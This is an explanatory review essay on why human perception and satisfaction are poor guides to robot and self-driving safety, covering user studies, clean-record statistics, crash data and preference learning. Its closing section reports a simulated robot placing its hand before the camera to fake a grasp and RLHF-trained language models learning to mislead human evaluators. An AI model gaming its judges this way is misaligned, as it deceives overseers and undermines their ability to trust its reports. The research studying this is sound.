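Researchers can study needless alarm with real machines, because they can keep the danger close to zero and change only how the behaviour looks. Molan, McCurry and colleagues did this in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025), using a four-legged robot and 21 participants. The robot took a screwdriver from a pegboard, walked towards the participant and dropped it about a metre in front of them. It walked at 0.5 metres per second in one trial and 2 metres per second in the other. The researchers told participants beforehand about the safeguards, which were the same in both trials and included obstacle avoidance, a limit on how far the robot could walk and an emergency stop.

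Participants still rated the fast robot as more dangerous, at 2.37 against 2.09 on a six-point scale (p = 0.02). The average difference was about 0.55 standard deviations of the individual differences, a moderate effect. This may not have been a mistake, because a robot moving four times as fast has sixteen times the kinetic energy and would do more harm if the safeguards failed. Participants may have been rating how bad an accident would be as well as how likely it was.

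van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, found a similar effect with 32 people in a moving driving simulator. The simulated car took a corner and braked for a stop sign, in either a calm or a more dynamic style. In half the runs, a pedestrian crossed at the sign. Participants continuously reported their comfort by turning a knob from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

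The car braked the same way with and without the pedestrian, and it always stopped in time. In the calm driving style, the pedestrian made no significant difference to comfort. In the dynamic style, the drop in comfort was about twice as large when the pedestrian was there. This makes sense if people care about what would happen if the brakes failed. But a program trained only on the car's motion would be given two identical runs with different ratings, and it might wrongly treat the difference as noise.

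Having some control also makes people feel safer. In another part of the self-driving study, participants could adjust the simulated car's speed with a keyboard but couldn't steer. They rated these drives as safer than the ones they could only watch (A12 = 0.60, p = 0.013). This feeling may have been partly justified, because slowing down before an obstacle reduces the danger. Birchler and colleagues suggest that participants may also have felt safer with some control because they distrusted the software.

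That distrust could lead people to demand more of machines than of human drivers. For example, somebody might happily pull out ten metres behind a passing car, but object when a self-driving car they're riding in does the same. To test for this double standard, researchers could show people identical drives and tell half of them that a human was driving. None of the experiments here did this, so they can't show how common the double standard is.

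### Who decides when to give feedback

A user may also feel unsafe without telling the system. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, placed 48 people in a virtual workshop, where they sorted crates that a robot carried back and forth. The robot's path crossed those of two other robots. Participants answered one question with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down: "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?"

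One group could open this question whenever they liked. For the other group, it appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Everyone then completed an eight-item questionnaire on how safe they had felt. The researchers excluded four people who had given no feedback, which left 44.

| | User chose when to answer | System asked |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Average answers per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
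| Thumbs-up | 78% | 93% |
| Factor by which the odds of a thumbs-up rose for each extra unit of perceived safety | 2.9 | 1.07 |

The last row is calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model and uses normalised questionnaire scores. Users who felt safer gave clearly more positive feedback when they chose the moment, but when the system asked, people gave almost the same answers however safe they felt. The estimated difference between the groups was 1.0 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so a difference probably exists but could be small or very large.

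This result may partly reflect how the prompt was timed and worded. It appeared just as the robot finished a task, which could have put people in a positive mood. The word "sufficient" may also have mattered. Coroiu and colleagues point out that the robot's distance was always technically sufficient, because it stopped whenever it came within a metre of anyone. A better prompt, perhaps one that appeared just after a close approach, might have done as well as letting users choose.

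The experiment provides much less evidence about physical danger. The researchers measured threat as the highest inverse time to collision in the five seconds before each answer, so higher values meant more threatening approaches. They suggest that user-initiated feedback is more sensitive to physical safety violations, but every interval for these effects included zero. For approaches to the participant, the estimates even pointed in the opposite direction. More threatening approaches were associated with slightly fewer thumbs-ups when the system asked for feedback, but had almost no association with approval when users chose when to give it. The experiment therefore supports using user-initiated feedback to learn how safe people feel, but it doesn't show that this feedback tracks the risk of a collision.

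An analysis of feedback can reasonably exclude the four silent participants, but a system that treats silence as satisfaction would have counted them as satisfied.

### When satisfaction and safety both improve

Users are sometimes happier with a system that really is safer. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) had 83 people drive in a realistic racing simulator. Participants drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with a new "human-centred" safety filter (29 people), a conventional one (29) or none (25), and then for another five minutes without help. The researchers told everyone that they might get help from an AI, so that merely expecting help couldn't explain differences between the groups.

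Both filters used the same learned estimate of how close the car was to a point where it could no longer avoid leaving the track or hitting another car. The conventional filter did nothing until the car reached that point, then took over completely. The human-centred filter stepped in earlier and, like the walking robot's filter, chose the command nearest the driver's that met a barrier condition. As a result, it intervened more often (30.3% of the time, against 19.7%) but changed the driver's commands less on average (0.184, against 0.305, on the researchers' measure).

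| Human-centred filter compared with | Failures per minute | Confidence in driving safely | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Significantly fewer | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Conventional filter | No significant difference | No significant difference | Significantly higher |

Failures here include leaving the track and colliding. The improvement over no filter came mainly from staying on the track, since the difference in collisions alone wasn't significant.

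Satisfaction and safety were both higher with the human-centred filter than with no filter. Drivers were also more satisfied with it than with the conventional filter, but the researchers couldn't detect a difference in safety between the two. Failures were somewhat rarer with the human-centred filter, so a larger study might find a difference. But a designer who had only the satisfaction scores would have declared it safer than the conventional one, which these results don't support. Drivers clearly noticed that the human-centred filter was smoother and left them more in control.

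The satisfaction questions asked whether drivers were happy with how the race went and whether it could have gone better, without mentioning safety. Satisfaction is still related to safety in a racing game, because a driver who leaves the track has to restart from a standstill and loses time. A person at home has no such reason to be unhappy with a delivery robot that misses a toddler by two centimetres, especially if they were in another room. Answers to the question about confidence in driving safely matched the failure results in both comparisons, which is some evidence for asking about safety directly.

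Even if satisfaction and safety improve together in one comparison, a designer can't use satisfaction as a substitute for safety. Suppose a car without a filter fails at one corner in 100. Filter A reduces this to one in 1,000 and brakes gently. Filter B reduces it to one in 10,000 but brakes abruptly. A study comparing A with no filter would find that both satisfaction and safety improved, and a study of B might find the same. But users asked to choose between A and B might well pick A, which fails ten times as often.

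For satisfaction to serve as a measure of safety, it would have to keep ranking new filters correctly by safety, including filters that differ in comfort. It would also help to know whether, among drivers with the same filter, the more satisfied ones had fewer failures. Group averages can't show this, since a filter could make the whole group safer and more satisfied even if the more satisfied drivers in it were no safer than the rest.

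### Which mistakes the studies could find

| Study | People accept danger | People reject safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| del Re and Olaverri-Monreal | Yes, if a short headway counts as danger | No, because the data contain no gaps that drivers refused |
| Birchler and colleagues | Yes, when the car leaves its lane | Partly, because a car can stay in its lane and still be unsafe |
| Molan and colleagues, robot trial | No, because safeguards protected everyone | Partly, because a fast robot would do more harm if the safeguards failed |
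| van Elburg and colleagues | No, because the car always stopped in time | Partly, because discomfort isn't always fear |
| Coroiu and colleagues | Only approval of close approaches, because the robot stopped before any collision | Only complaints without a close approach, and the estimates are imprecise |
| Oh and colleagues | Not from group averages | Not from group averages |

Accepting danger is the more serious mistake, but it's harder to study. Researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to a robot that might injure them, so they use recordings, simulators or machines with many safeguards. As a result, they can more easily find people who worry too much about a safe robot than people who worry too little about a dangerous one. Simulators can include crashes, as in the self-driving and racing studies, but participants know these crashes won't hurt them.

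### How judgement changes with experience

Experienced drivers tend to report less risk in the same situation. In earlier work, He and colleagues fitted a formula to people's ratings of simulated motorway merges, where 0 means no risk and 10 is the highest rating. With the terms for braking and the driver's gender held fixed, it reads:

perceived risk = constant − 2.473 × ln(gap in metres) − 0.038 × years with a licence

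The formula predicts that someone with 30 years of driving experience will rate the risk of a merge about 1.1 points lower than someone with two years. The experienced driver would rate a car merging 10 metres ahead about as risky as the newer driver would rate one merging 15 metres ahead. The formula doesn't show which of them is right. Experienced drivers may be calmer because they can handle the situation, or because they have learned to ignore the danger after years of close calls without a crash.

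People's judgement of a car's safety can also shift within a single session. Some participants in the driving simulator said that seeing the calm car brake in time for the pedestrian increased their trust. Before the last four runs, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant then thought that the dynamic car had become more aggressive, and was surprised to learn that it had driven exactly as before. One person's reaction proves little, but it shows how a warning could lead someone to complain about behaviour that hasn't changed.

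More worryingly, trust may make people less watchful. Oh and colleagues saw a hint of over-reliance in their racing experiment. Both groups with a filter drove their fastest laps while it was on, then slowed down in the final session without it, while the group that never had a filter kept improving. These differences weren't significant, and slower laps don't show that anyone stopped paying attention. The drivers may have had less practice at judging when to brake.

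Molan and colleagues point to a related finding from driver training. When new drivers learn evasive techniques, especially how to handle skids, their crash rates go up, possibly because they feel safer and take more risks.

This evidence is indirect and doesn't establish that drivers who supervise automation on real roads watch less as their trust grows. To test that, researchers would need to follow drivers for weeks or months, record where they look, and use a closed track to measure how quickly they respond when the car makes a mistake. They would also need to ask drivers about their trust throughout the study, because drivers may look away more for other reasons, such as boredom.

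A fall in complaints may only mean that the user has grown more tolerant. A designer could check by occasionally replaying a run that the user rejected earlier, without telling them. If the user now accepts it, their standard has changed, and the fall in complaints isn't good evidence that the machine is safer.

### Questionnaires

Researchers often don't ask users about safety. In their review of 20 publications on robots that learn from human feedback, Coroiu and colleagues found that researchers studied satisfaction more often than any other psychological factor, typically with a general usability questionnaire. Only one of the 20 measured perceived safety, and only one measured trust. Most of this work therefore can't show whether satisfied users felt safe.

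When robotics researchers ask people how safe they feel around a robot, they often use the Godspeed perceived safety scale. People rate themselves on three items, from anxious to relaxed, from agitated to calm, and from quiescent to surprised. These are all emotions, and a person can be relaxed next to a dangerous machine. Molan and colleagues developed a broader scale with 12 questions. Three are about feelings such as nervousness, three about possible pain and injury, three about how threatening the robot seemed, and three about how alert the person felt.

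To develop the new scale, the researchers showed videos of robots to 340 people and used their answers to cut 22 candidate questions to 12. They confirmed the scale's structure with another 159 people, then tested how well each scale predicted people's rankings of three robot videos. One group of 104 ranked the videos by danger and another of 124 ranked them by safety. The new scale fitted both sets of rankings better, with AIC scores (lower is better) of 511 against 607 for danger and 600 against 732 for safety.

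This makes it the better measure of perceived danger. However, the rankings came from the same people who filled in the scales, so the test compared opinions with other opinions, not with injuries. Molan and colleagues warn that perceived and actual danger don't match perfectly. Scores also depend partly on the viewer. In the video studies, people with a more negative attitude towards robots tended to give higher danger scores (correlations between 0.23 and 0.55).

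The wording of individual questions matters too. In the racing study, each topic had one positive and one negative statement so that the researchers could check whether people answered consistently. They measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when answers to related questions rise and fall together. Alpha was 0.71 for satisfaction and 0.67 for confidence in driving safely, which is acceptable or nearly so for two questions. It was only 0.18 for predictability, so whether people called the AI's actions predictable had little to do with whether they said those actions had surprised them. A designer who asked only one of these questions could have drawn the wrong conclusion without noticing.

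### Knobs, keys and faces

Continuous input devices can show which moment of a drive bothered the user, which a questionnaire at the end can't. Huang, Yang and Hu (2025), in *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, showed 20 licensed drivers 113 clips of real drives, totaling an hour and 14 minutes. Participants rated the risk by holding down one of five keys. The video played only while they held one, so they couldn't watch without giving a rating.

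The researchers then used these ratings to train a model that predicts perceived risk. Because individual ratings are noisy, they accepted a rating as a true label only when enough participants agreed at that moment. This is a reasonable way to find out what drivers generally think, but a whole group can miss the same danger. The clips deliberately left out drivers' blind spots, so participants could all have agreed that there was no risk even if a cyclist was riding in one. The model predicted the ratings with 87.91% accuracy, but the researchers tested it only on moments where people had agreed. That figure also measures how well the model predicts opinions and doesn't measure how well it predicts crashes.

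Pressing keys or turning a knob takes effort and may distract people. Van Elburg and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a camera could read people's feelings instead. They applied facial emotion recognition to the most uncomfortable condition, the dynamic drive with the pedestrian. After excluding people whose faces the software couldn't read or whose comfort ratings were inconsistent, they had 24 participants.

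Fifteen of the 24 passengers showed no detectable reaction. Of the nine who reacted, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression. The software is known to confuse fear with sadness or surprise, but the researchers also checked the videos and found no visible reactions it had missed. Yet the knob recorded clear discomfort during the same kind of drive. A system that treated a neutral face as approval would therefore have misread many uncomfortable passengers, and relying on smiles would have been even worse.

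Facial expressions became even less informative when events were repeated. Only one of the participants who reacted the first time reacted as strongly when they saw the event again. Of the others, about half reacted more weakly and the rest showed no similar reaction. Their knob ratings stayed fairly consistent, so the missing expressions don't mean that people had become comfortable.

Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, did somewhat better. A model that used only skin conductance predicted the knob setting with an average error of 1.66 points on new data. A model that used only the car's acceleration had an error of 1.33, and combining the two gave 1.35. The acceleration model had an unfair advantage because the car repeated the same movements in every run of a given style. Skin conductance also varied between people on the same drive, which could help a system learn individual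 differences. But it responds in similar ways to fear, motion sickness and mental effort, so a designer would still have to determine the cause of each response.

The simulator also had a large red emergency stop button. None of the 32 participants pressed it or said they had felt a need to. The button was there for protection, not feedback, but a program that learned only from stops would have recorded all of these drives as safe, including those in which the knob showed that people were uncomfortable.

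## What can a user not learn from watching?

People misjudge some of what they see a machine do. But even a user who spotted every collision and near miss, and never raised a false alarm, could judge only the runs they watched.

### What a clean record shows

Let p be the failure probability, the chance that one run ends in an unsafe event. If the runs are independent and the system doesn't change between them, then

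P(no failure in n runs) = (1 − p)^n

A delivery robot that fails once in 1,000 trips would almost always look perfect to a user who watches only 30 trips. The chance that all 30 go well is 0.999^30, or about 97%.

The designer can also ask how large p could be before 30 clean trips became surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had a chance of 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

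95% upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trips the bound is 9.5%, so a robot that fails on almost one trip in ten could still complete all 30 without a failure by luck. For a large number of trips, n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The chance that the robot's failure rate is below 9.5% also depends on how often such robots usually fail, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

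| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure probability | Chance that a robot failing once in 1,000 runs looks perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Cosner and colleagues' walking robot made nine outdoor runs before its user was satisfied. Its settings changed between runs, so even an upper bound of 28% on its failure rate would be optimistic.

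Whether 30 runs are enough depends on how much harm a failure does. A bound of 9.5% may be acceptable for spilled drinks, but it isn't for injured children. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the user would have to watch about 3,000 trips without a failure. At five minutes a trip, that takes about 250 hours, and the user might have to start again after an update that changes the robot's behaviour.

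### From trips to deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to deaths on American roads, treating each mile as a run. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

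Estimating a fleet's death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate its rate to within 20%. That would take a hundred cars about 400 years. A safer fleet would need even longer because deaths would be rarer.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for, but it doesn't settle the question, because the record includes at least one fatal crash. A news report from Arizona, *Data* (2026), describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove off. The Waymo may not have been to blame, but the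 human death rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault.

With one death on record, the upper bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. Even with no further deaths, the fleet would need roughly 435 million miles for that bound to match the 2016 human benchmark. That benchmark also covers every kind of road, while Waymo's figures come from city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths statistically.

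Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles. Here the evidence is strong:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo published these figures about its own cars, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that they crash less often than human drivers. The institute examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. As Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, after excluding minor bumps that people rarely report. The comparison is imperfect because half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, against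 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes do less harm. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the results also differed by city, with Waymo's crash rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

### What one passenger sees

A passenger can't detect even a large difference in injury crash rates, because almost all passengers would have uneventful rides at either rate. At Waymo's rate, somebody who rides 500 miles in driverless taxis has a 99.97% chance of never being in an injury crash. At the human rate, which is more than five times higher, the chance is 99.81%.

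Passengers in Singapore were satisfied with self-driving vehicles that had driven relatively little. The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads* (2026) gives the official figures for January to September 2026. The vehicles covered about 189,300 km without an accident that injured anyone, and 98% of 2,330 surveyed passengers said they had felt safe. They rated their rides 4.8 out of 5 stars on average.

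The passengers may well have been right about their own rides, which averaged about 5 km. But the fleet drove only 189,300 km (about 118,000 miles), so the upper bound on its injury crash rate is roughly 25 per million miles, nearly seven times the human benchmark in Waymo's cities. A fleet that matched that benchmark would have about a 64% chance of having no injury crashes over the same distance. Singapore's roads are different, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale. The vehicles may be very safe, but neither the survey nor the mileage can establish that yet.

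### How people weigh rare harms

A designer could describe the risk to the user instead of showing thousands of runs. The user might choose between a robot that hits somebody once in 1,000 trips and a slower one that hits somebody once in 10,000. To learn from this choice, the program needs a model of how people weigh outcomes and their odds when they choose.

Most preference-learning programs assume expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed from experiments, makes two main changes. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for rare events at either extreme. One formula for the weight is

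w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. A smaller γ gives rare events more weight.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested what happens when a robot's program assumes the wrong model. They used two risk-sensitive profiles, one with values from Tversky and Kahneman's work and one with stronger distortions. For losses, the exponents are 0.69 and 0.50, which give these weights for the worst outcome:

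| Actual chance of a collision | Weight, Tversky–Kahneman profile | Weight, strong profile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| 2% | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 21.9% |

In the first profile, the user therefore gives a one-in-1,000 chance of collision about 22 times its proper weight. A program that assumes expected utility can only account for this caution by inferring that the user considers a collision about 22 times worse than they really do. Loss aversion would add to this error. The inferred penalty would be far too high where collisions are more likely, since the same user gives a 10% chance less than twice its proper weight.

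In the experiment, a simulated robot moved among simulated pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. It could choose among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, the researchers ran 50 simulations and recorded the clearance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress towards the goal, smoothness and collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. One program learned from their answers by assuming that users judged actions by expected utility, while another estimated both the user's values and their distortions.

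The researchers measured regret in scenes that were new to the program. Regret is the difference in value between the action the user would choose and the one the program chose. When the users followed expected utility, the simpler program had the lowest regret. When they followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory program's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the simpler program's regret stayed higher. Tung and colleagues plot these curves, averaged over five random seeds, and call the advantage substantial, but don't state the regret values.

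This shows that using the wrong model can make results worse, but not which model fits real users. All the preferences were simulated, and each program did best with users who followed its own formula. The simulations also couldn't represent very rare harms. With 50 runs per action, the smallest nonzero collision chance they could estimate was 2%. A collision with a one-in-1,000 chance would not occur in any of the 50 runs about 95% of the time, and then even the most risk-sensitive simulated user would ignore it.

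### Learning the odds by watching

Those simulated users also knew the odds of every outcome they compared, which a person watching a robot doesn't. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes decisions from description, as when someone reads a drug leaflet, from decisions from experience, as when they cross a busy street. People tend to overweight rare events when they decide from description, but act as if they underweight them when they decide from experience.

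*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* explains how researchers usually study this. Participants see two buttons on a screen, and each press draws a payoff from a distribution they don't know. In one version they press as often as they like before making a single choice that counts, while in others every press counts.

Experience can reverse a preference quickly. In one task, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20, so the average loss was the same either way. At first they tended to take the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback they preferred the gamble. A robot's user might at first insist on a slow, cautious route, then grow impatient with it after a few fast trips without a collision.

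Sampling explains part of this. Imagine 1,000 people who each watch 30 trips by a robot that fails once in 1,000 trips. About 970 of them see no failure. The other 30 or so see at least one, so the failure rate appears to them to be at least 3.3%, more than 30 times the true rate. The average of what they all see is about right, but nearly everyone underestimates the risk and a few are badly frightened.

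Psychologists disagree about whether sampling error fully explains the gap. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that it does, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain. Another proposed cause is recency. A user who saw a collision on the first day may give it little weight after two quiet weeks. *Experience and rationality under risk* adds that the original finding concerned people's choices. People can choose as though a rare event hardly matters without giving it too low a weight in prospect theory's formula.

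This disagreement matters in practice if the user has seen a few failures. Showing them more runs should correct a sampling error, but might not help if they mostly remember the latest runs. If the user has seen no failures, the disagreement hardly matters, because even a perfectly rational viewer cannot tell a one-in-1,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk after 30 clean trips.

In preference learning, a correction that suits people who are told about risks could therefore make matters worse for a user who learns about them by watching. A program designed to correct for people exaggerating rare collisions will discount this user's caution, even though the user is probably not cautious enough. The prospect-theory program of Tung and colleagues estimates the distortion from the user's choices, so it could in principle adjust. But someone who has never seen the robot hit anyone may make the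 same choices as someone who doesn't mind if it does. The designer could tell the user the true odds, but measuring them would take far more runs than the user was going to watch.

### Conditions nobody demonstrated

The bound for a clean record also assumes that the user watched a fair sample of the robot's future trips. Suppose 2% of a delivery robot's trips take place at night, but the user watches 300 trips, all in daylight. If all of them go well, the bound for daytime trips is 1%. Night trips have no bound, so the robot might fail on every one. The overall failure probability could then be as high as 3%, and watching more daytime trips could never bring the bound below 2%.

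Choosing trips at random corrects the bound on the robot's overall failure rate, but not the bound on its failure rate at night. A random set of 30 trips has about a 55% chance of including no night trips. In that case, the user can still conclude that the robot fails on at most 9.5% of all trips, but a person who receives deliveries only at night learns nothing from that bound.

Even Waymo's large record has gaps like this. Its published crash comparison excludes freeways, and the cities it covers get no appreciable snow. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because its cars kept entering active construction zones. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the company's recall filing lists 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9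 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. These incidents are consistent with low crash rates on city streets, but a satisfied passenger who had ridden only on those streets had no evidence about closed freeway lanes.

### States nobody can see

Some hazards stay hidden even when the user is watching at the right moment. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes this problem for robots that steer by camera. A single image of a car near the edge of a track doesn't show how fast the car is moving. A series of images does, but it can generally still fit several physical states of the car, some of which may lead to a crash while others don't.

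The researchers therefore have a program use recent images to estimate the probability that the car will be safe a certain number of steps later. They want these estimates to be calibrated, so that when the program gives a 90% chance of safety, the car stays safe about 90% of the time. In tests on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole and small physical cars, calibrated probabilities were easier to predict many steps ahead than a plain "safe" or "unsafe". A human viewer with the same images faces the same limit, however good their judgement.

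Safety may also depend on the machine's internal state, which a user can't see. AutoSpies describes a second Waymo recall, over a crash in May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward and crashed. A passenger who saw it stop could reasonably have concluded that it obeyed hand signals, but couldn't have seen whether the software would still act on the signal once the officer was out of sight.

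In Singapore, a self-driving car was turning left on a green light while two pedestrians were at the crossing. When one of them stepped out, the car braked and steered away, and the safety operator on board did the same. The Straits Times reports that, according to the car's data, it had detected both pedestrians and had been tracking them all along. A bystander couldn't have told whether the car had been tracking the pedestrian or had detected them only at the last second. Nor can a bystander tell whether a car that passes a pedestrian smoothly has detected them or is driving as it would if the pavement were empty.

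Hidden states can also mean that a large number of runs provides little evidence. Suppose one delivery robot in 20 leaves the factory with a weak wheel bolt that will break within a year. A user watches a single robot with a good bolt make 300 trips without a failure and calculates a failure probability of at most 1%, but 5% of the robots will lose a wheel. The formula fails because all 300 trips used the same bolt, so they amount to one observation of this hazard. Watching 300 different robots make one trip each wouldn't necessarily help either, because a weak bolt can look fine until it breaks.

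### Concentrating rare cases in a simulator

Engineers can test how a system handles rare events without waiting for them to happen. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need methods besides road tests, and GlobalSpec lists several, including simulators, accelerated tests and tests of particular scenarios. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software in simulation. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

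Simulation can save a huge number of runs. To see why, split the failure probability by type of situation:

failure probability = sum over situations of (chance of the situation × chance of failure in it)

Suppose a child runs in front of the delivery robot on one trip in 1,000. A user who watches 30 trips will probably not see it happen. An engineer can simulate it 300 times, and if the robot never hits the child, its chance of hitting a child in that situation is at most about 1%. Such collisions would then happen on at most about one trip in 100,000. To see 300 real encounters, a user would have to watch about 300,000 trips.

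But this calculation needs information that the simulator doesn't provide. If children actually run out on one trip in 100, the risk is ten times higher than the engineer thinks, so somebody has to measure how often it happens in real homes. The simulated children also have to move like real ones, and the robot's simulated cameras and brakes have to be as imperfect as the real ones. The result covers only this situation, while the total risk comes from every situation, including those nobody has thought of. Records of human crashes won't include all of them. Few human drivers would forget an officer's signal because a lorry passed between them, so the records might never include the situation that the Waymo handled wrongly.

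Engineers can set hidden states in a simulator, such as worn brakes, but only if they know those states matter and include them in the model. When a program learns the simulator from recordings instead, Mao and colleagues found that small errors in the predicted images can compound over time, until the images no longer resemble those used to train the safety evaluator. They reduce the problem by adjusting the evaluator until it gives consistent answers for several altered copies of the same image. This helps with visual distortions, but a consistent answer can still be wrong, and the adjustment doesn't address situations missing from the recordings.

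A simulator can still make better use of the user's time. Users learn very little from watching a robot make 30 trips through an empty corridor, but after 30 simulated encounters with a running child, they can say how close is too close. The designer should then calculate the overall risk from measured frequencies rather than ask users whether the robot seems safe in general, because watching 30 simulated emergencies in an hour does not improve their sense of how often real ones happen.

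## What happens when a system is trained to satisfy its judge?

In the studies so far, a judge's mistakes were mostly accidents. A passenger misjudged a gap or happened to see only easy trips, and the mistake had no effect on how the machine was built. Training a system to satisfy the judge changes this, because it keeps whatever behaviour the judge approves of, including behaviour that only looks safe. Approval that was a good guide to safety before training can therefore be a poor one afterwards.

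### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose a designer has 100 versions of a delivery robot's controller, and a user scores each one. Let

satisfaction = true safety + error

where true safety and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Satisfaction is then a decent measure of safety, with a correlation of 0.71.

The designer keeps the version with the highest satisfaction score. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. Satisfaction has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages about 3.5. Safety and error vary equally, so each makes up half of any score on average, and the chosen version's expected true safety is only about 1.8.

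The contest was still worth holding, because the winner is much safer than a typical version. But its score is twice its true safety, and a designer who could see true safety would have found a version with a true safety of 2.5. Scores also predict safety less accurately among winners than among ordinary versions. If the designer held many such contests, the correlation between satisfaction and safety among the winners would be only about 0.39.

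Whether a second test exposes the error depends on what caused it. If the cause was the user's mood that day, new scores for the winner would average 1.8. If the cause was a blind spot, such as a camera angle that hides how close the robot gets to people's feet, the same user would keep giving the winner 3.5.

In this model, more selection always helps a little, but it could do harm if a few versions fooled the judge completely. Suppose one version in 1,000 is dangerous but looks perfect. A designer who chooses among three versions has a 0.3% chance of having one like this among them. With 100 versions the chance is about 10%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%.

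### The hand in front of the camera

In early work on simulated robots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips, fitted a reward model to their answers, and trained the robot to score well on that model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). People gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 such answers. Giving those answers took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

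The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators had described the picture accurately, but a flat picture doesn't show depth. This probably mattered little at first, since a robot that moves at random rarely lines its hand up with the camera, but it mattered once training rewarded the robot for doing so.

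### Do language models learn to mislead people?

People who judge text face a similar problem, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing argument. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach Christiano and colleagues used, makes this worse. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and argue for each answer, or to write programs. They paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators weren't told whether an output came from a model before or after training.

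| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. The 58.5% error rate on the reading questions was worse than guessing, since each question had two possible answers. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

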